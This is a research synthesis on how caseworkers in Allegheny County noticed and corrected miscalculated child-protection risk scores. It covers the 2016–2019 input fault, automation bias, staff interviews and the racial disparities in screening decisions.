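# Human oversight of algorithmic risk scores in public services: how errors are found and what access to source records contributes

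## How a risk score reaches a case worker, and how it can be wrong

A risk score is a number that a computer calculates from stored data to rank people or cases by the estimated chance of some outcome. Child protection agencies use such scores to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate, and benefit offices use them to choose which claims to check for fraud. Related formulas set how much home care a disabled person receives. An official often makes the final decision, and the agency relies on that official to notice when the score is wrong. Most of the direct evidence on whether officials notice, and how much reading the files behind the score helps them, comes from child protection agencies in Pennsylvania and Colorado.

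The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the best documented of these tools. Staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used it since August 2016, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page. The county has published enough for an outsider to follow a score from beginning to end.

### From the record to the decision

A case begins when somebody, perhaps a neighbor or a teacher, reports a worry about a child to the county's hotline. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect. The county can screen other reports in, which means sending them for investigation, or screen them out, which means closing them without one. The score informs that choice. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built the first version of the tool and describe the steps for using it in *Developing Predictive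 Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). A call screener takes down the details, looks up the people involved in the county's databases, rates risk and safety, and only then runs the tool. The screener then makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides.

The tool runs with one click. A program gathers the source records on everyone in the report. These are files and database entries from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health services, plus birth records in later versions. From these records, the program computes inputs, also called features, each of which is a single fact expressed as a number, such as the number of reports about a child in the past 365 days. The first version computed more than 800 inputs per person and gave weight to 112 of them.

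The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In current versions, this is the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The program then converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the children's records that the developers used to build the scale, so a 20 places a child in the riskiest five percent but does not by itself give a probability. When a report names several children, staff see only the highest score.

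Policy also determines what appears on the screen. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), describes two special displays. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects screening in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects screening out. In all other cases staff see the number and get no recommendation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The county originally called its high-risk label a "mandatory screen-in," although supervisors could override that too.

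### Five kinds of fault

Something can go wrong at each stage, and the stage determines who has any chance of noticing.

The record may be false or missing. A caller may have lied, a clerk may have typed the wrong date, or a report may never have reached the database. Lawful deletion also leaves gaps. Under Pennsylvania's rules, an unfounded report is removed after one year and 120 days, and the program cannot read it after that, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) mentions in a note that an input takes the value zero when the data behind it are missing, which makes gaps hard to spot. Zero earlier reports can therefore mean that there were none or that the computer found none. Many groups of inputs include a separate marker for missing data, but screeners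 do not see it.

An accurate record can be filed under the wrong person. The county's software estimates which database entries belong to the same individual, and it misses some duplicates. One person then has two identity numbers, and the score can leave out the records filed under the second. If the software instead merged two people under one number, it would add a stranger's history to a family's score.

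The program may compute an input wrongly even when it has the right records for the right person. In Allegheny, the scripts for some inputs at first searched the final database tables, but at the time of a call the information was still in temporary ones. Each input also had its own script, so staff had to fix a shared mistake separately in every script that contained it. When the categories for behavioral health diagnoses changed, the scripts still ran, but they no longer counted what the researchers had counted when they set the weights. Miscalculated inputs changed live scores in the tool's first years, which later let researchers see how screeners responded to wrong scores.

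A risk score can be calculated correctly and still mislead if the model predicts a poor substitute for the real concern. The developers cared about serious abuse and neglect, but deaths and near-deaths were too rare to model, and for most reports the county had no meaningful finding on whether maltreatment had occurred. They instead had the model predict removal from home and, in the first version, a further call to the hotline. They dropped the further call in the second version, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes that led to repeated calls about the same issue.

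Removal is an imperfect measure of danger because it also reflects the authorities' decisions. The county responds that a judge orders each removal, with lawyers for all sides present. Vaithianathan and colleagues accepted the concern as valid and compared the second version's scores with hospital records. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for injury, compared with children in other reports. The figure was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children. This evidence suggests that removal is a usable guide to danger, though a rougher one for Black children.

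The remaining possible fault is in the threshold, the score above or below which the tool makes a recommendation. The county set the original mandatory threshold to catch as many as possible of the children who had suffered a fatal or near-fatal injury from maltreatment. It would have caught 60 of 123 such cases while flagging 24 percent of all reports. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but sent more families through investigations they did not need. Source records cannot settle where a threshold belongs, and the county has changed the one for low-risk reports. In 2019 the low-risk rule covered scores of 10 or less where every child was at least 12. By 2024 it covered scores of 12 or less where every child was at least seven. A report about one eight-year-old with a score of 12 would have received no recommendation under the earlier rule and a default closure under the later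 one.

A score can be calculated correctly even when the outcome it predicts does not happen. In the developers' test data, about 55 percent of children with a score of 20 went into care within two years, but the scores of those who did not were no more mistaken. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that forecasts about people carry a degree of uncertainty that neither a model nor an expert can remove. A calculation error exists on the day of the call, whatever happens to the child afterwards. It is a difference between the shown score, which the worker saw, and the correct score, which the same model gives when the program computes its inputs properly.

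### An invented family, and who could catch the mistake

The family and the weights in this example are invented. A neighbor reports that two children, aged eight and ten, are often alone at night. The county's files hold four earlier reports about them from the past year. The model's other inputs about the family contribute a total of −2.9. The four reports add 1.4 through several inputs, which are counts for different periods, a yes-or-no flag for any earlier report, and tallies by type of allegation. The total is −1.5, and a standard logistic conversion gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18 percent. Suppose this falls in the 17th rank.

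When a faulty query returns zero for all of those history inputs, the total drops to −2.9, the probability to about 5 percent and the score to 6. Under the 2024 rules, the screener would have seen the correct score of 17 as a number, with no recommendation. Because both children are over seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" instead of the 6, and the software has already selected closure.

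| Person | Source records | Input values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call screener | Yes, plus the call itself | No | Number or label |
| Supervisor | Largely through the screener's account | No | Number or label |
| Investigator | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor with full access | Yes | Yes, from stored runs | Yes |
| Family | Only what it knows of its own history | No | No |

The screener has the best early chance to notice the error. She can open the file, find four reports and wonder why the family was scored as low risk. This only hints at an error, since other inputs might have lowered the score and the tool does not show her their values. But four reports in a year and two children alone at night may be reason enough to recommend an investigation, even if she does not diagnose the fault. The supervisor's chance depends on whether the screener mentions the earlier reports, because nothing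 looks wrong if she passes on only the allegation and the label.

An auditor can establish the fault for certain with a recomputation check, which rebuilds the inputs from the source records and compares the result with what staff saw. This is possible because the first version of the tool stored every run along with its inputs, as Vaithianathan and colleagues describe. The stored run has zero reports where the file has four. Finding the cause takes longer, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services concluded that its original design had kept too few of the intermediate steps between record and input. If the four reports were unfounded, the law will eventually require their removal, and an auditor who checks after that will find an empty file that matches the zero. A recomputation check also cannot expose a false record, because rebuilding an input from a false record reproduces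 the false score.

To do that, the agency needs someone who knows the facts, often the family. In the invented case, the family knows at least some of its history but sees neither the score nor the zero. It also has no reason to complain, because the mistake led the county to leave it alone. If the mistake had instead led the county to investigate, the investigator could not have seen the score either.

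### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A case worker who can open the file may still not weigh it against the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the contradicting information must be available, even if the person has not noticed it. A worker who follows a wrong score because she cannot open the file lacks information, which is a different problem from automation bias, and training her to be more skeptical would not give her anything to check the score against.

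In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. Closing the invented family's report because of its label would be an error of this kind. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. If a stranger's jail record raised a quiet family's score from 6 to 18, and the mismatch was in the file, sending an investigator because of the label would be an error of commission. An investigation may reveal the mistake, but once a report is closed, usually nobody has a reason to look at it again.

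Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool even when its output is informative. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term for people who have seen the tool err. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses it for any resistance, conscious or not, to algorithms that demonstrably outperform human judgment. A screener who caught the false 6 last week and disregards a correct 17 this week would fit both definitions.

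Outside observers can easily see either tendency where it is absent. Screeners hear the call and have information the model lacks, so a departure from the score may be good judgment. Agreement can also have causes other than misplaced faith in the score. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves right. In Allegheny, a supervisor who overrides the high-risk default has to justify it in writing. The field studies, experiments and laws that follow bear on how strong these pressures are among working officials and what can counter them.

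### One wrong score or many

A screener who catches the wrong score in the invented family's case has dealt with a single-case error, a mistake in one person's score. She doesn't yet know whether the query failed for this family alone or for hundreds. A systematic error, which alters many scores in the same way, can be nearly invisible to her. It may move most scores by only a point or two, so that each looks plausible, and the scores that look odd reach different screeners, since the county had 23 call screener positions in 2019.

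An analyst could find the same fault quickly without opening a file. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 percent of families normally have an earlier report and the share falls to 20 percent in the week after a software update. The analyst could tell from the drop that something had broken, but could not tell from the totals that a single family's history is filed under a duplicate identity number.

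According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, managers review monthly quality reports, and screeners can use a feedback function to report scores that seem wrong. Screeners' reports can reveal a pattern if someone collects them and looks for a common cause. Before launch, researchers scored the same historical cases in the county's system and in their own to check that the results agreed. This tests the formula and weights well but is a weak test of live inputs, because historical cases have complete records and a call in progress does not.

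## Allegheny County, 2016 to 2019: what screeners did when the scores were miscalculated

Until February 1, 2019, the program that looked up a family's records during a call to Allegheny County sometimes returned zeros where the records held other values, so screeners saw scores computed from those zeros. Tests on historical cases were unlikely to reveal this fault in the live scores. Researchers later obtained the shown score, the correct score and the decision for thousands of real reports. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, it would be unethical to show officials wrong scores as an experiment, so the accident provided rare evidence of how working officials handle them.

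### The tool as the county first used it

The version that went live on August 1, 2016 used a separate model for each of its two predictions. The placement model scored each child's risk of being removed from home, and the re-referral model scored the risk of another call to the hotline after the county had screened out a first report. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two children scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scored 7 and 11, so the screener saw 15. She could not tell from that number which child or outcome it referred to.

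The "mandatory screen-in" label depended only on the placement model and appeared when any child's placement score was 18 or more. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) describes a screen that displayed either the label or the score. For a child with a re-referral score of 20 and a placement score of 12, the screen would have shown a 20 and no label.

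The reports in which staff had a choice fell under "general protective services," which covers neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and other concerns short of abuse. These made up 79 percent of reports in 2017. Staff could close such a report, investigate it, or visit the home before deciding, which the county calls a field screen.

The county also changed the screeners' job when it introduced the tool. Previously, screeners gathered information and supervisors decided what to do, according to *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation of the rollout by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates. Under the new procedure, the screeners who had opened the files were the first to say what should be done about them.

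### Zeros in the score, history in the file

Failed queries gave the model wrong values for counts, such as the number of earlier reports, and for yes-or-no inputs, but left the source records intact. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that screeners did not know about the fault but could open the databases where the correct values were stored. They could look in KIDS, the county's child welfare case system, and in ClientView, which displays records from many agencies.

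Neither group of researchers traced the zeros to a cause in the code. The scripts that searched the wrong database tables during a call could have produced them, but nobody has publicly linked the zeros to that mistake.

In a 2022 version of their study, De-Arteaga and colleagues published counts for 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The score shown was too low in 53 percent of them, too high in 24 percent and exactly right in 22 percent. Most of the errors were small. Scores that were too low were more common because putting a zero in place of a missing input usually removes a sign of risk, although it can raise the score if that input had a negative weight. Some differences were unrelated to the fault; for example, the person listed as the alleged perpetrator during the call might have changed by the time the researchers obtained the corrected inputs.

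The effect on the mandatory label was much larger:

| Correct placement score | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 891 | 1,958 |
| Under 18 | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the reports that should have carried the label did not. In 223 of those 1,958 reports, the overall score was still correct. This could happen when zeros pulled the placement score below 18 but a higher re-referral score kept the overall score unchanged. In such cases, a screener would have seen a correct score and no label, with nothing to indicate an error.

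### What staff did with the wrong scores

The original 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports in which someone had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate.

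The researchers first checked whether the tool had changed screeners' decisions, since resisting a wrong score means little if screeners ignore all scores. The overall share of reports screened in stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But among reports whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share screened in rose from 58 to 71 percent, while staff investigated fewer reports with low and moderate scores.

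The researchers then grouped reports by shown score and found that staff did not simply follow the number. Staff treated reports with similar shown scores differently when their correct scores differed. Among reports with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated around 30 percent of reports with the lowest shown scores, but very few of the reports whose correct scores were that low.

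Staff sent reports that should have carried the mandatory label to investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that they avoided many errors of omission.

Staff did less to correct for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. At most of the scores they saw, they screened in reports with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. The exception was at the top of the scale, where they screened in 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label but 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

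That nine-point difference is weak evidence. The later version of the study has only 41 wrongly labeled reports. If the earlier one had about as many, the margin of error around 57 percent is roughly 15 points, so the true rate could easily have been 66 percent or more.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that the imbalance may arise because overestimates are harder to spot, or because staff prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed case. The first explanation fits what screeners can see in the records. When a score is too low because it leaves out past history, the file still contains the earlier reports, which are reasons to investigate. When a score is too high, the screener may find nothing unusual in the file and then has to decide whether the score is wrong or reflects something she missed.

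Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied how Maryland judges responded to sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe that study as the closest to their own. In violent cases, judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Allegheny's staff, by contrast, were better at resisting errors that pointed toward doing too little.

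### Comparing reports with the same correct score

The underestimated scores tended to belong to families with earlier reports, because the mistaken zeros could not lower the count for a family that had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues confirmed that the errors followed a pattern by training two models to predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Both did substantially better than chance. Neither the researchers nor the county could recreate the fault, so nobody can calculate what wrong scores the tool would have given to reports from before the launch.

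The 2022 version used a regression, a statistical method for comparing cases while holding other recorded facts constant, in this case the month, the screener, the type of allegation and the correct score. Among cases with the same correct score, a displayed score that was too low would have made an investigation less likely if staff had followed the screen, and would have made no difference if they had corrected every error.

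Reports with underestimated scores had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated. Even perfect correction would not raise this ratio above 1, so these families probably differed in ways that neither the correct score nor the other recorded facts captured. The outcomes support this explanation. Among investigated families, those with underestimated scores had about 2.8 times the odds that the county would offer services or reopen an old case. Staff were right to look into these reports, but some of the apparent correction must reflect how serious the cases were.

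The regression also makes the mandatory label look worse than the 2020 paper did. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for reports with a wrong label and an overestimated score as for unlabeled reports with similar correct scores, and the investigations of the wrongly labeled reports seemed less likely to end in services or a reopened case. With only 41 such reports, neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but they still concluded that staff showed a tendency toward automation bias when the label appeared. In the 2020 paper, staff had appeared to resist wrong labels because they screened in fewer of those reports than of labeled reports overall, which is a less useful comparison.

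An ordinary score may therefore affect staff decisions differently from a default that requires a supervisor's approval to reverse. In Allegheny, the fault removed far more labels than it added, so staff rarely faced wrongly added labels, the error they seemed least able to resist. If the fault had mostly added labels, the office might have looked much worse at correcting mistakes.

### New and experienced screeners

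De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff could correct the scores because they had learned the job without them. If so, the safeguard would weaken as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports both before and after the scores were introduced, with 16 junior screeners who started afterward and 49 temporary screeners.

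Senior screeners screened in more reports than junior screeners at every displayed score. Junior screeners followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners.

Screeners' experience before the tool apparently made almost no difference to how they handled underestimated scores. Among reports without a mandatory label, those with underestimated scores were more likely to be investigated than correctly scored reports that looked similar on the screen. The difference was 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary ones.

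The comparison cannot show what would happen in an office where nobody had worked without the tool, because the junior screeners shared an office with experienced colleagues and a supervisor had the final say on every report. The records also combine a new screener's recommendation and the supervisor's judgment of it into a single decision.

An audit that compares screeners' decisions with the scores they saw can be misleading when those scores are wrong. In the same data, staff during the fault period were 3.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about a Black child than one about a white child with the same displayed score. The gap almost disappeared when Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether the score was too low, too high or correct. White children's scores were more often too high, so the same displayed score could stand for different levels of calculated risk.

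An auditor unaware of the fault might have blamed the screeners for the whole gap. But a gap of 5.5 points at the same score remained after the repair, and it fell below one point only when the researchers also allowed for the allegations and other details of each report. The researchers do not rule out that those details themselves reflect unequal treatment.

### Did anyone detect the errors?

A screener can make a sensible decision despite a wrong score without suspecting that the score is wrong. She may have made up her mind before she saw it. This matters for access to records because checking a score against a file is different from judging the call on its merits and paying little attention to the score.

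The first version of the tool did not use the allegation as an input, and Vaithianathan and colleagues say screeners had often relied heavily on the allegation. If serious allegations tend to concern families with long histories, a screener who went by the allegation alone would investigate many of the families whose scores the zeros had lowered. In the data, she would seem to be correcting the scores.

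Cheng and Chouldechova's results give a sense of how much this could explain. Among reports with the same displayed score, those with underestimated scores were 27 percentage points more likely to be investigated, before adjusting for anything else. The difference fell to 16 points when they adjusted for the month and the supervisor, and to 12 when they added facts about the report, such as the allegations, the ages of those involved and whether the caller was a professional legally required to report. More than half of the original difference therefore overlaps with things a screener could have known without looking up the family's history. The remaining 12 points may come from the records, or from parts of the call that the data do not include, such as the caller's tone or background noise.

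Screeners' accounts to Hornby Zeller Associates support both explanations. Before the launch, they reported checking KIDS for every report, so they would routinely have seen a family's earlier dealings with child welfare. They searched the wider records in ClientView less consistently, some for nearly every report and others for fewer than half. A search usually took 10 to 15 minutes but could take an hour or more for a family with a long history, and some of the information was out of date. A missing child welfare report was therefore easier to notice than a missing record from another agency.

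In a follow-up survey in early 2017, five of 18 screeners said they rarely or never used the tool to inform a recommendation. Three explained that they had already formed their recommendation before running the score. Eleven said they rarely or never went back for a more thorough search when the score was high, mostly because they had already searched. One answered that "the score stands for what is pulled", an assumption that the fault made unsafe. The survey had no equivalent question about low scores, where most of the errors were.

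After the launch, staff investigated more of the reports that should have carried the mandatory label. This is especially hard to explain as a reaction to the tool, because most of those reports did not carry the label, and staff investigated them as often as the ones that did. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this surprising. They note that the scores shown for most of these reports were still fairly high, and that scores were off by more than five points in only 10 percent of cases. They also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

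A change in the county's rules offers another explanation. In their 2020 study, De-Arteaga and colleagues attributed the rise in investigations to the tool because they saw no policy change around the launch. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes one. When the county introduced the tool, it also began to require a home visit if a report was the family's fourth within two years and the county had investigated none of the earlier ones. To apply that rule, someone has to count the earlier reports, and the families it covers are the kind whose scores would drop if the program returned zero for that count.

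The rule could therefore have led staff to investigate underestimated reports even if nobody doubted a score. The same policy change also lowered the age below which a child's report always required a visit, from seven to four, which may have had the opposite effect for some families. Neither group of researchers separated the effect of these rules from that of the tool. If the fourth-report rule prompted many of the investigations, access to records still mattered, but an instruction to look for one particular fact protected the families.

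None of the studies can directly measure how much access to source records contributed, because every screener had it throughout. De-Arteaga and colleagues called it "a key contributing factor" in 2020, after discussions with county staff. In 2022 they wrote more cautiously that access to the underlying data, and time to inspect them, may have been important. A direct test would need a group of screeners who could not open the files, or at least a log of which records each screener had opened before deciding, and the researchers had neither.

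They also considered what would have happened if the tool had displayed its inputs. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" when the file contained four earlier reports would have had a good chance of finding the fault. But she might also have accepted the summary and never opened the file, which would have made errors of omission more likely.

The correct score is only the model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it may be wrong for the child. Investigation results provide a partial check. In the 2020 data, among investigated reports with shown scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated and 15 percent of the rest. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly, but they could read the same family history that should have raised it. Nobody knows what investigations would have found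 in the reports that staff closed. Cheng and Chouldechova say that their study examines patterns in decisions and cannot judge the quality of those decisions.

### Odd scores and the discovery of the fault

Although screeners did not know about the fault, many had seen scores that looked wrong. In the follow-up survey, 13 of the 18 respondents said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate given what they knew about the family. Two said this happened a moderate amount, three said rarely, and none said never. The respondents made up most of the county's 21 screeners at the time. The fault continued for about two more years.

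Some of these suspicions probably concerned correct scores. Screeners complained that the tool could not take into account that a family was improving with the help of services, or that the score had little to do with the situation the caller described. These are objections to what the model measures and would apply even if every input were right. A supervisor who heard that a score "seemed off" could easily have taken it for another such complaint.

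When asked what they did about a doubtful score, nine screeners said they told a supervisor, three said they went back to KIDS or ClientView, and one relied on the research already done. Only one mentioned contacting the technology staff, the people who could examine a query. Most of these responses could lead to a better decision about the family, but they would not get the error fixed unless the supervisor passed the problem on.

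Screeners had noticed at least one technical problem that the county repaired early. A few had raised concerns about the accuracy of scores when the same person appeared in a report under duplicate identity numbers, and the county corrected the problem in November 2016. Screeners could see the duplicates on the page, but they could not see a zero inside the calculation, which often made the score only a point or two too low.

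The fault also affected scores in the period that the county's outside evaluators studied. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children from before the tool's launch with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. They counted an investigation as accurate if the county took further action or received another report about the child within 60 days. By that measure, accuracy rose after the launch, but part of the gain faded, and it faded faster for Black children. For children whose reports the county closed, accuracy may have fallen slightly. Because most of the tool's scores were at least slightly wrong, these results do not show how well a properly working version would have done.

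The problem continued after the county switched to the second version of the model in December 2018. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to February 1, 2019. The published accounts give little detail about how the fault was found. In their 2020 paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote only that it "was discovered," and in 2022 they credited the county without naming a person or a method. They also praised the county for disclosing the fault, since such faults are common but rarely admitted publicly. Other agencies that rely on their staff to report strange scores would benefit from knowing whether one of the screeners' complaints eventually reached someone who could examine the query, or whether an analyst found the zeros independently.

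## Allegheny County: how screeners decide to disagree with a score

Decision records show how often Allegheny's staff departed from a score, but not why. In July 2021, a research team visited the county's hotline office to find out and later published two papers. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe how staff used the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combine the same interviews with the county's decision records. (This is Hao-Fei Cheng, not the Cheng who compared senior and junior screeners.)

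The team interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They also watched 11 of the 13 at work, asking them to think aloud, and saw screeners make seven recommendations with the tool and supervisors make 14 decisions. The county had repaired the miscalculated scores more than two years earlier, so the team could not observe how staff had coped with them.

### What came from the records and what from the call

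One screener recalled a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of the child's father. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff saw no other sign of immediate danger, so they overrode the score.

Feuding parents can produce a high score because the model gives weight to earlier reports. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener review a report about a divorced couple who had reported each other three times. The county had not substantiated any of the reports, and the screener thought they were probably retaliation. The records showed how many reports there were and how each had ended. Screeners judged callers' motives partly from phone conversations with people connected to the case.

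In another case, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, so it could not count the relative as a risk. Staff screened the report in because of what the caller had said.

All three scores may have been calculated correctly from the county's data. An auditor who recalculated them from the source records would probably have got the same numbers, because the missing facts were about who was in contact with the child or why somebody had called. Staff described the jailed father and the visiting relative from memory, and the researchers do not report what later happened to the children, so the cases are good evidence of how staff reason but not of whether they were right.

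Staff also found reasons to disagree in the records. One screener saw that a parent with a criminal history had since had a clean record for ten years, and decided that the history no longer mattered. Another reviewed a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool recommended closing the report, but the screener considered the allegation serious, found a similar earlier report in the family's history, and planned to override the recommendation.

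Staff sat close together and often discussed scores that puzzled them, which gave them another way to check the scores. During the visit, a screener who had previously taken a call about a family asked a colleague to make sure a new report listed the right family members. This could catch a wrong name, which brings a stranger's records into the score and is hard to notice in any one file.

Kawakami and colleagues believe their observations support De-Arteaga and colleagues' earlier suggestion that staff corrected wrong scores by comparing them with other information. Staff did make such comparisons during the visit, but in these examples they mostly questioned whether a recorded fact mattered or added one that no database held. Finding four reports in a file that were all left out of the score is a different task, and staff would need to know that the score should have included them.

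### Guessing what the tool counts

Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. One screener asked an interviewer to explain it, and another wondered whether dead relatives could affect a score. Several did not know whether the program read databases they could not easily open themselves, so they could not be sure which records to check a score against.

The county had withheld this information from staff on purpose, although it publishes detailed documentation online. The people who designed and ran the tool worried that staff who knew the inputs would change what they entered to get the score they wanted. The worry had some basis, since one participant believed that the type of allegation affected the score and was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly.

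Staff had not been trained on the tool's inputs, so they experimented. They placed informal bets on a score before running the tool, and sometimes ran it with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect. The screener then took a case with an earlier truancy allegation, added new allegations of neglect and a caregiver's drug use, reran the tool, and saw the score go up. The county had added broad types of allegation to the model in 2018.

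Many of the staff's guesses about how the score worked were partly right. For example, they believed that it rose with the number of people in a report. The model does give positive weight to the numbers of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but it gives negative weight to the number of children.

One screener wanted to be able to remove an item from the calculation and see how the score changed. That could have confirmed whether the jailed father's records caused the high score. It might also help staff find technical faults. If removing a parent with a long history barely changed the score, a screener would have reason to ask whether the program had read that history. The small change wouldn't prove a fault, since an item can have little weight or overlap with others.

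In one of the informal experiments, a supervisor ran the tool several times on the same report and saw the score change from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the inputs. A fault or an update somewhere in the databases could have caused this, but the supervisor could not tell from the screen. Experiences like this led some staff to distrust the tool in general, which would make them less likely to use its correct scores too.

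### The racial gap under a rule and under staff decisions

Cheng and colleagues also examined how staff disagreement with the score affected Black and white children. They compared staff decisions on reports from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and no others. The rule would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff, who had the tool but made their own decisions, screened in 62 percent of Black children and 53 percent of white children, a gap of 9 points.

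In April 2022, shortly before the paper was published, the county told the researchers that an identity variable in their data contained duplicates and sent them a corrected dataset. It also recommended a better way to exclude families who already had an open case. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gap became 17.9 points under the rule and 7.1 points for the staff's decisions, so the main finding held.

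The revision weakened the case for comparing staff with a threshold of 15. Cheng and colleagues had chosen that threshold partly because it would have investigated about as many children as staff did. In the revised data, it would have screened in about 59 percent of Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47 percent. A much stricter rule, which investigated only the children who qualified for the mandatory label, would have had a gap of 11.7 points, which is closer to the staff's gap but still larger.

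For both Black and white children, staff investigated some reports that the rule would have closed and closed some that it would have investigated. They were more likely to overrule an investigation if the child was Black, and a closure if the child was white. In the interviews, six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a long history of contact with public services or the authorities, and too low if they didn't. Black families tend to have more of this history, so correcting for it would narrow the racial gap even if staff paid no attention to race.

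The researchers watched one such correction. A judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was in custody. The family had used public behavioral health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already locked up and an investigation would achieve nothing.

Five screeners said they considered race directly, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One was reviewing a report about a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals, and believed that his dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. Other staff said they never considered race.

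Some of the narrowing may not have come from staff's judgment. Cheng and colleagues applied their rule to the correct scores, but for much of the period staff saw miscalculated ones, which were more often too high for white children. Staff who followed those scores would have tended to investigate more white children than the rule called for, without knowingly disagreeing with a score.

A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, since a higher rate of investigation may be justified for a group whose children face more danger. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how much of the gap that staff removed was unwarranted.

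### Whether staff or the score were more accurate

Cheng and colleagues originally found that the rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. They counted an investigation as right if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a closure as right if neither happened.

The corrected data reversed the result, with 48.4 percent for the rule and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate, so the original figures are not good evidence that staff made worse predictions.

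Staff will probably still do poorly on this measure, because most of them are not trying to predict removal. They look for signs that a child is unsafe now, asking callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents have drug problems. Several also doubted that removal was a good guide to abuse. One said that many placements follow conflicts in which a teenager refuses to go home, and another pointed out that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely.

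The comparison itself is also limited because, when staff close a report that the rule would have investigated, nobody can observe whether an investigation would have led to removal. The measure also counts an investigation as a mistake if the family receives help and the child stays safely at home.

### Decisions before and after the tool

A later study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), credits the tool with reducing racial disparities. It compared nearly 80,000 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, between January 2010 and September 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Afterward, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the highest scores, it shrank by 6.0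 points, or about two-thirds.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county on other projects. They disclose this in the paper, along with interests in a data analytics consulting company. Their involvement is a reason to examine the study's assumptions closely, although other researchers can ask the county for the same data.

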